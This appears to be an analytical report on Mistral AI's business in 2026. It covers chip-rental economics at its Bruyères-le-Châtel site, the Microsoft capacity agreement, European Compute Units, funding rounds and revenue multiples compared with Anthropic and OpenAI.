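Mistral doesn't publish an hourly price for renting its chips. A rough starting point is the $5 or so an hour that Hugging Face charges for an H200, an older Nvidia chip. A GB300 is faster and should rent for more, but customers who reserve thousands of chips for years usually get a large discount.

Suppose Mistral rents out the 13,800 chips at that price. The example also needs some assumptions about costs:

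- The chips cost $830 million, the full amount of the loan, and lose their value evenly over five years.
- Mistral repays the loan in five equal yearly payments at 8% interest.
- Space, electricity and staff cost $100 million a year.

If customers rented all 13,800 chips for all 8,760 hours of the year at $5 per chip per hour, Mistral would earn $604 million in revenue. The table shows the first year at two lower occupancy rates.

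| $ million | 90% rented | 50% rented |
|---|---|---|
| Rental income | 544 | 302 |
| Space, electricity and staff | −100 | −100 |
| Depreciation | −166 | −166 |
| Interest | −66 | −66 |
| **Profit before tax** | **212** | **−30** |
| Cash left after operating costs and loan payments | 236 | −6 |

Depreciation is the part of the chips' cost that Mistral counts against each year's income. The profit calculation subtracts depreciation rather than loan repayments, because subtracting both would count the chips twice. The cash line subtracts the full loan payment of $208 million and leaves out depreciation.

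The site breaks even at 55% occupancy. Its costs barely change with occupancy, so nearly all extra rent above that level is profit, and Mistral's losses grow just as quickly below it.

Profit depends on price as well as occupancy. At 90% occupancy, Mistral needs about $3.06 an hour to break even, so a 40% discount to a large customer would eliminate the profit. The chips could also lose value faster. Mistral received its first GB300s in December 2025, and seven months later it was planning to add Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. If the GB300s last only three years, depreciation rises to $277 million a year and the profit at 90% occupancy falls by half, to $101 million.

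The 50% column also applies to a site where every chip is busy but Mistral uses half of them itself. Rent from the other half wouldn't quite cover the costs, so Mistral's half would have to earn money through its models or save money Mistral would have spent on other companies' clouds.

Mensch told the inquiry that €10,000 a year buys about one kilowatt of computing power. At that price, 44 MW would bring in roughly €440 million a year, or $511 million, which is close to the income at 90% occupancy. He also estimated that a gigawatt could generate around $20 billion a year from AI services. That comes to $880 million for 44 MW, 46% more than from renting out every chip at $5 an hour. If he is right, Mistral should earn more by selling AI services than by renting out chips, as long as enough customers want its models.

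### The Microsoft agreement

Long-term tenants reduce the risk of idle chips, and Microsoft is the largest that Mistral has announced. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" under which Microsoft will use part of the capacity that Mistral is adding in Europe, which includes thousands of Vera Rubin chips. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft already owned shares in Mistral and didn't get any more through the deal.

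BTW Media says the companies did not disclose the exact amount, contract length, payment schedule, sites, or who bears the cost if chips sit idle. The last point could decide whether the deal is profitable. Mistral would be close to the 90% case if Microsoft has to pay for a fixed number of chips whether or not it uses them, but would keep most of the risk if Microsoft pays only for what it uses.

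It is also unclear whether Microsoft will pay anything in advance. The Reuters headline describes Microsoft as "funding" the expansion, but the joint announcement describes a commitment to use capacity. Mistral may have to borrow to buy the chips and repay the loan from Microsoft's payments.

Even at the low end of "multibillion", the deal would be large for Mistral. If Microsoft committed $2 billion over five years, it would pay $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's annual run rate in January. At $5 per chip per hour, $400 million would rent about 9,100 chips for a year, which fits the "thousands" in the announcement. If Mistral's other customers paid $1 billion a year, Microsoft would provide 29% of its revenue.

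The deal also helps Mistral sell its models. Microsoft added Medium 3.5 and the document reader OCR 4 to its Foundry marketplace and put Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants. Companies can run Mistral's open models through Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on a customer's own machines, even without an internet connection. Microsoft and Mistral plan to look for customers together and pay for some of the customers' trials.

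These sales need no new data centre, so Mistral could earn revenue from them straight away. They also increase its dependence on Microsoft, which would be a shareholder, a distributor and probably Mistral's largest customer.

### European Compute Units

On 11 August, Mistral introduced the European Compute Unit, which lets other customers make a multi-year commitment to buy computing capacity before Mistral builds it. The commitment later converts into access to that capacity. The first buyers were ASML, the travel software company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM. The commitments last around five years and buyers can't leave early, according to The Next Web, which cites an interview with Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix.

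Mistral hasn't published the price of a unit, the number of units each buyer took or the delivery dates, so the five commitments could be worth €50 million or €5 billion in total.

O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *La Machine #88*, compare selling the units to the way developers finance power stations. Lenders want signed customers before they pay for a data centre, but customers want to see the data centre before they sign. A binding five-year commitment gives Mistral a signed customer to show a bank. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Mistral's competitor Cohere, told journalists in Paris that Europe needed advance purchases like these to get more computing capacity.

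The buyers take on considerable risk in return. A company that commits in 2026 doesn't know which chips will be standard when its capacity opens, or how far rental prices will have fallen. Construction could also run late. If Mistral fixed the price at $5 an hour per chip and the market rate fell to $3, a customer with 1,000 chips would overpay by $17.5 million a year and couldn't leave the contract. The contracts may adjust prices to the market, but then Mistral would carry more of the risk.

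Buyers can use the units for any product on Mistral Compute, including models and bare chips. This makes the commitment more useful to them, but some of the revenue may replace other sales by Mistral. CMA CGM, for example, could use its units for AI services that it would otherwise have bought through its existing partnership with Mistral.

### What can count towards 2026

A commitment becomes revenue only when Mistral provides the service. The table applies that rule to the loan, the capacity already in use and the two summer announcements. "Contracted ARR" includes signed contracts that haven't started.

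| Source of money | Revenue in 2026 | December run rate | Contracted ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already rented to customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral models sold through Microsoft | Yes, as customers use them | Yes | Only if customers commit to spending |
| Microsoft's use of new capacity | Only if some opens in 2026 | Only if some opens by December | Yes, from July if Microsoft has to pay a minimum |
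| European Compute Units | No, until capacity opens | No, until capacity opens | Yes, from August |
| The $830 million loan | No | No | No |

Advance payments wouldn't change this, since Mistral can't book them as revenue before the capacity opens.

Microsoft's commitment could bring in a little revenue before the Vera Rubin chips generate any, which probably won't be until 2027 or later. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure* (2026) reported that Azure customers would "soon" be able to use Mistral's French data centres, which suggests Microsoft may start with existing capacity.

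The 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel could matter much more. If Mistral had rented out half of them at $5 an hour each by December, they would add about $302 million to its annual run rate, about half the increase it needs to get from January's $400 million to $1 billion. If those chips started earning on 1 October, they would add only about $76 million to 2026 revenue. A new site therefore contributes much more to Mistral's run-rate target than to a billion euros of sales within the year.

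The target would be even easier to reach if Mistral used contracted ARR. If Microsoft's deal were worth $3 billion over five years, it would add $600 million on the day of signing, enough to reach $1 billion without any other growth. But Mistral's ARR target in September was $1 billion, the same as in February. Mistral probably leaves out the Microsoft commitment, since counting it would have given the company good reason to raise the target. Or it may count the commitment but have fallen short on other sales.

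### Has Mistral become an infrastructure company?

FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) argues that Mistral has changed its line of business. An AI laboratory hires researchers and buys computing time, while an infrastructure company also has to find land and electricity, keep thousands of chips working, and replace them before they become outdated. This work opens a larger market to Mistral but also brings new costs, competitors and dependencies.

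Selling computing capacity has so far changed Mistral's spending more than its revenue. The company had no outside computing customers until March 2026. That month, it took out a loan for computing equal to two-thirds of the $1.28 billion that investors had put in by 2024.

Revenue could follow within a few years. At the rent in the example, a fully occupied 44 MW site earns about $13.7 million per megawatt a year. If Mistral had 200 MW and rented out half of it at that rate, it would earn about $1.4 billion a year, more than its ARR target for 2026. Software revenue would have to grow well beyond that target for Mistral to remain mainly a software company.

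Mistral presents selling computing capacity as part of its AI work. When it announced Mistral Compute in 2025, the company said the service grew out of the platform it had used to train its own models. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the money from the September funding round would power Mistral's models and pay for frontier AI research. Mensch argues that a company selling AI to businesses needs to own everything from the chips to the applications.

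Owning chips could make research cheaper. In the example, a fully used site costs about $2.75 per chip-hour, including depreciation and interest, which is 45% less than renting the same chips at $5. Training a large model needs many chips for only a few months, and Mistral can rent them out between training runs if it can find customers for short periods.

But research alone can't explain the size of the plan. Mistral trained Large 4, its biggest model, on 3,800 chips, about a fifth of the 18,000 it had running in June. At the Bruyères-le-Châtel site's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt would power more than 300,000 chips, over 80 times as many as Large 4 needed. Future models will need more chips, and Mistral also has to run its models for a growing number of users. Even so, a company with Mistral's revenue could pay for a gigawatt of capacity only if customers used most of it.

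O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand accept that Mistral is putting more money into running models for customers, but deny that it has given up on developing them. They argue that training is expensive and happens in bursts, while companies run models every day and pay for reliability as well as intelligence. On this view, Mistral can succeed without the best model if it offers a good choice of models on computers that European customers trust.

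That is a sensible strategy for a company that can't match American spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $44.9 billion on capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026. But Mistral would have to compete with cloud companies that can borrow more cheaply and buy far more chips, and its models would have to stay good enough to earn more than renting out computing capacity alone.

Infrastructure spending can badly strain even an established business. The US software company Oracle's debt reached $129.5 billion as it built and leased data centres for AI, and S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above junk. Mistral's limited recourse loan exposes the parent company to much less risk. But future lenders may ask for stronger guarantees because the next sites will cost billions and depend heavily on a few customers.

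## What did investors pay for Mistral's revenue?

When Mensch gave his forecast at Davos, Mistral's latest valuation was €11.7 billion, or 39 times its last reported annual recurring revenue (ARR). In September 2026, investors valued the company at more than €21 billion. That was about 24 times the $1 billion of ARR it expected to reach by December, and probably more than 30 times its sales at the time. Investors paid less per dollar of sales for Anthropic, which was growing faster.

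### The rounds so far

The €11.7 billion valuation came from a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, according to Citizen Digital. It is a post-money valuation, which includes the new money, so the investors valued the existing business at €10 billion and got 14.5% of the company. ASML invested €1.3 billion, more than three-quarters of the total, for a stake of about 11%.

Mistral's €11.7 billion valuation is the price of the new shares multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone paid for the company. ASML, as the lead investor, had the most influence over the share price.

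| Date | Amount raised | Post-money valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | €240 million | Lightspeed |
| December 2023 | €385 million | About €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | About €5.8 billion | General Catalyst |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Over €21 billion | Samsung Electronics |

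The figures for the first three rounds come from press reports from the time. They add up to about $1.2 billion, slightly less than Sacra's figure of $1.28 billion for Mistral's total funding by 2024.

In June 2024, investors valued Mistral at about 300 times the $20 million run rate it had reached by the following January. Mistral had hardly any sales when they invested, so they were paying for the founders' research and the company's prospects.

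### Revenue multiples

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue. Investors often use it for companies that don't yet make a profit. Mistral's September 2025 valuation gives two multiples, depending on the revenue figure:

- €11.7 billion ÷ €300 million of ARR in September 2025 = 39
- $13.8 billion ÷ $400 million run rate in January 2026 = about 34

Asplund gives the second figure, which is lower only because revenue had grown since September while the valuation stayed the same. ASML paid the first multiple, or a higher one if the ARR included contracts that Mistral hadn't started billing. If those contracts made up 19% of the ARR, ASML paid about 48 times actual sales.

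A high multiple can be reasonable for a fast-growing company. If its sales triple in a year, a price that was 39 times annual sales at the start is 13 times annual sales by the end.

Revenue multiples also don't account for costs. A euro of licence revenue is worth more to investors than a euro from renting out chips, because more of it is usually profit. Mistral's move into selling computing capacity should therefore lower its multiple, even if it raises the company's total value.

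Comparisons with similar companies don't narrow the price much. The companies ASML used to value its stake had multiples from 13.7 to 108.9, which would value Mistral at €4 billion to €33 billion on ARR of €300 million.

### The September 2026 round

According to Mistral AI, Samsung led the €3 billion round, and the co-leads were PSG Equity, an existing investor, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish investment firm EQT manages. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) gives a more exact valuation of €21.3 billion.

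At a valuation of €21 billion, the new investors got about 14% of the company. Excluding their money, the company was valued at €18 billion, 54% more than a year earlier. ASML also took part. If it hadn't, its stake would have shrunk to about 9.5% but been worth €2 billion, up from the €1.3 billion it paid.

Mistral hasn't published how much each investor put in. Over the summer, Samsung was rumoured to be discussing an investment of about €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Mistral raises record EUR 3 bln in Samsung-led funding round*. That would have bought a little under 5% of Mistral.

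Mistral's valuation changed little during the summer. Dina (2026) reported in *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* that the company was already discussing a €3 billion round at about €20 billion on 12 June. The US order to Anthropic came the same day, so it seems to have added at most about €1 billion to the valuation.

### Which revenue figure to use

At the exchange rate in Landauro and Howcroft, €21 billion is $24.4 billion. The revenue multiple at this price depends heavily on which revenue figure is used.

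| Revenue figure | Amount | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 run rate, the latest published | $400 million | 61 |
| August run rate, if Mistral was on track | $720 million to $780 million | 31 to 34 |
| Estimated revenue for 2026, if Mistral meets its December target | $659 million | 37 |
| ARR forecast for December | $1 billion | 24 |
| Revenue for 2026, as AFP reported the forecast | €1 billion | 21 |

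The August estimate is the fairest basis because it is closest to Mistral's sales when the investors bought their shares. The popular figure of 24 is based on revenue that includes four months of growth that hadn't happened yet.

On the estimate above, investors paid 37 times Mistral's 2026 revenue. Mistaking the Davos forecast of a €1 billion run rate for €1 billion of sales during 2026 would lower the multiple to 21 and make Mistral look more than 40% cheaper than it was.

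The same mistake can reverse a comparison between companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had $10 billion in annual revenue in 2025. The actual figure was $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. Quartz probably used the run rate, which Futurum puts at $9 billion at the end of 2025.

In early 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, which was 83 times its 2025 revenue but 27 times its February run rate. Mistral's multiple of 34 is also based on a run rate, so the right comparison is with Anthropic's 27, not its 83.

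### Anthropic and OpenAI

Asplund's figures for early 2026 put Mistral's multiple above those of three competitors.

| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $13.8 billion | $400 million | 34 |
| Cohere | $7 billion | $240 million | 29 |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI | $500 billion | $20 billion | 25 |

Better information about the US companies was available by the autumn. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It then sold shares in an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported that it raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

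| Company and date | Valuation | Revenue measure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, September | $24.4 billion | $720 million to $780 million, estimated August run rate | 31 to 34 |
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion | $47 billion, run rate | 21 |
| Anthropic, November | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion, third-quarter revenue times four | 22 |
| OpenAI, November | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion, annualised revenue | 25 |
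| OpenAI, November | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion, third-quarter revenue times four | 31 |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports OpenAI's as about $10 billion.

Mistral's multiple was about 50% higher than Anthropic's in the same year. Faster growth can't explain the difference, because Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter, or about 13% a month, while Mistral needs 9% a month to meet its target. OpenAI is a closer match. Its annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), yet investors had paid 25 times that amount.

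If Mistral's multiple is based on future revenue, Anthropic's should be too. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). Investors who bought at a $965 billion valuation in May paid about 15 times Anthropic's run rate two months later, compared with the 24 times that Mistral's investors paid for the revenue they hoped to see in four months.

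Accounting differences make these comparisons approximate. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ARR was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put its annualised revenue at $50 billion. Blake attributes part of the gap to accounting treatment. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the lower figure raises OpenAI's revenue multiple from 18 to 25 without any change in its business.

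Similarly, Anthropic's multiple may be too low because its revenue includes the share of sales that cloud companies keep. Nearly half of its revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If they kept 20% of those sales, Anthropic would keep about 90% of its revenue and its multiple would be about 25, still well below Mistral's.

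### What the price assumes

A simple calculation shows how large Mistral would have to become to justify its price. Suppose that:

- investors want to earn 20% a year for five years;
- at the end, Mistral is worth 25 times its annual profit after tax;
- it issues no more shares in the meantime.

The company would then have to be worth $24.4 billion × 1.2⁵ = $60.7 billion, which requires an annual profit of $2.4 billion. The revenue needed depends on the profit margin. The last column assumes that Mistral reaches its $1 billion target in December 2026 and has five years to grow from there.

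| Profit margin after tax | Revenue needed in five years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24.3 billion | 89% |
| 20% | $12.1 billion | 65% |
| 30% | $8.1 billion | 52% |

All three growth rates are far below Mistral's 2025 growth, but very few companies grow by more than 50% a year for five years.

Anthropic's results suggest that the lower margins are more realistic. Its adjusted operating margin was 19% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nolan, and 11% in the third, according to Mowshowitz. Those figures exclude tax and the cost of paying staff in shares, so a comparable after-tax margin would be lower. Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion second-quarter revenue on computing. Mistral could do better if it sells many on-premises licences, since those customers pay for their own chips.

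Mistral will probably issue more shares, contrary to the assumption above. Mensch estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity takes $50 billion of investment and brings in $20 billion a year in revenue. At that ratio, $12.1 billion of revenue from AI services would take about $30 billion of investment, more than the whole company is worth. Lenders and landlords would provide some of that. But if new shareholders ended up with 30% of Mistral, revenue at a 20% margin would have to reach $17.3 billion, which would require growing 77% a year.

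To justify the price, Mistral would therefore have to do much more than meet the December target. It would have to keep growing very quickly into the 2030s, and it would probably also need better margins than Anthropic has had so far.

### Investors with other reasons to pay

An investor who accepts an annual return of 8% instead of 20% would need Mistral to reach only $7.2 billion in revenue at a 20% margin, which means growing 48% a year. Several of Mistral's shareholders have reasons to accept a lower return.

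Industrial companies led the last two rounds. ASML wants AI in its machines and Samsung makes memory chips for AI servers, so both could benefit from Mistral's success in ways its share price wouldn't reflect. Mistral plans to spend some of the new money on computing infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*), so part of it will probably go to Nvidia, which also owns shares in Mistral.

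Public investors have aims beyond profit. In *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the Scaleup Europe Fund as belonging to the European Commission. Luxembourg, which uses Mistral's software in its administration, also invested for the first time. A government that worries about losing access to American AI may treat its stake partly as insurance, since the investment would help keep a European supplier in business even if the shares lost money.

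PSG Equity, which co-led the round, and funds managed by BlackRock also paid this price, with purely financial aims. They have no chips to sell and no public mission, so their investment is good evidence that the price wasn't simply a subsidy.

But Mistral's investors may have had more protection than the headline price suggests. Investors in private companies often get a "liquidation preference", the right to recover their money before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is sold. If an investor paid €1 billion for 4.8% of Mistral and the company later sold for €10 billion, ordinary shares would return about €480 million, while a standard preference would return the full €1 billion. A post-money valuation applies the price of the protected shares to every share, so it can overstate what the company is worth. Mistral hasn't published the terms of its shares.

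The comparison with Anthropic gives a rough idea of the premium. At Anthropic's multiple of 22, an August run rate of $750 million would have valued Mistral at $16.5 billion, about a third less than investors paid. The gap may partly reflect a small company's greater room to grow and Mistral's position as Europe's main AI developer.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the weeks after Mistral's round. Major US stock indexes reached seven-month lows on 19 November because of worries about AI, Stan reported. Anthropic's shares began trading that day.

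The US developers got lower valuations than they had hoped for. OpenAI first sought $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, and settled for $1.25 trillion, 11% less. In late October, Tully expected Anthropic to list at between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion. Anthropic priced its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, though they rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

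Investors had therefore become more cautious, but were still paying high multiples for the leading AI developers. If Mistral's valuation fell by the same 11% as OpenAI's, it would be about €18.7 billion, well above the valuation at which ASML invested in 2025.

If the multiple fell to 15 times revenue, Mistral would be worth only $15 billion (€12.9 billion), even if it met its December target. To keep its September valuation at that multiple, it would need ARR of $1.6 billion.

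Mistral's shares don't trade publicly, so its official valuation won't change until it sells shares again. It raised €3 billion in September, before the worst of the fall, which gives it some time. But its data centres will need billions more, and at a lower valuation, existing shareholders would have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. They gave up about 14% in September. If investors valued the business at €10 billion before the new money, raising another €3 billion would mean giving up 23%.

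### A stock market listing

Mistral still has no immediate plans to list. In September, finance chief Johan Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the company had no ongoing discussions about an IPO. He said an IPO was always an option, but its timing was "still up in the air".

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public listing, more than three times Mistral's valuation. OpenAI aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes, and could compete with Mistral for investors if both sold shares that year.

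A listing would also give investors much of the information they now lack about Mistral. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It also disclosed that the number of companies paying more than $100,000 a year had risen from 950 to 11,900 since September 2025. Mistral hasn't published either figure.
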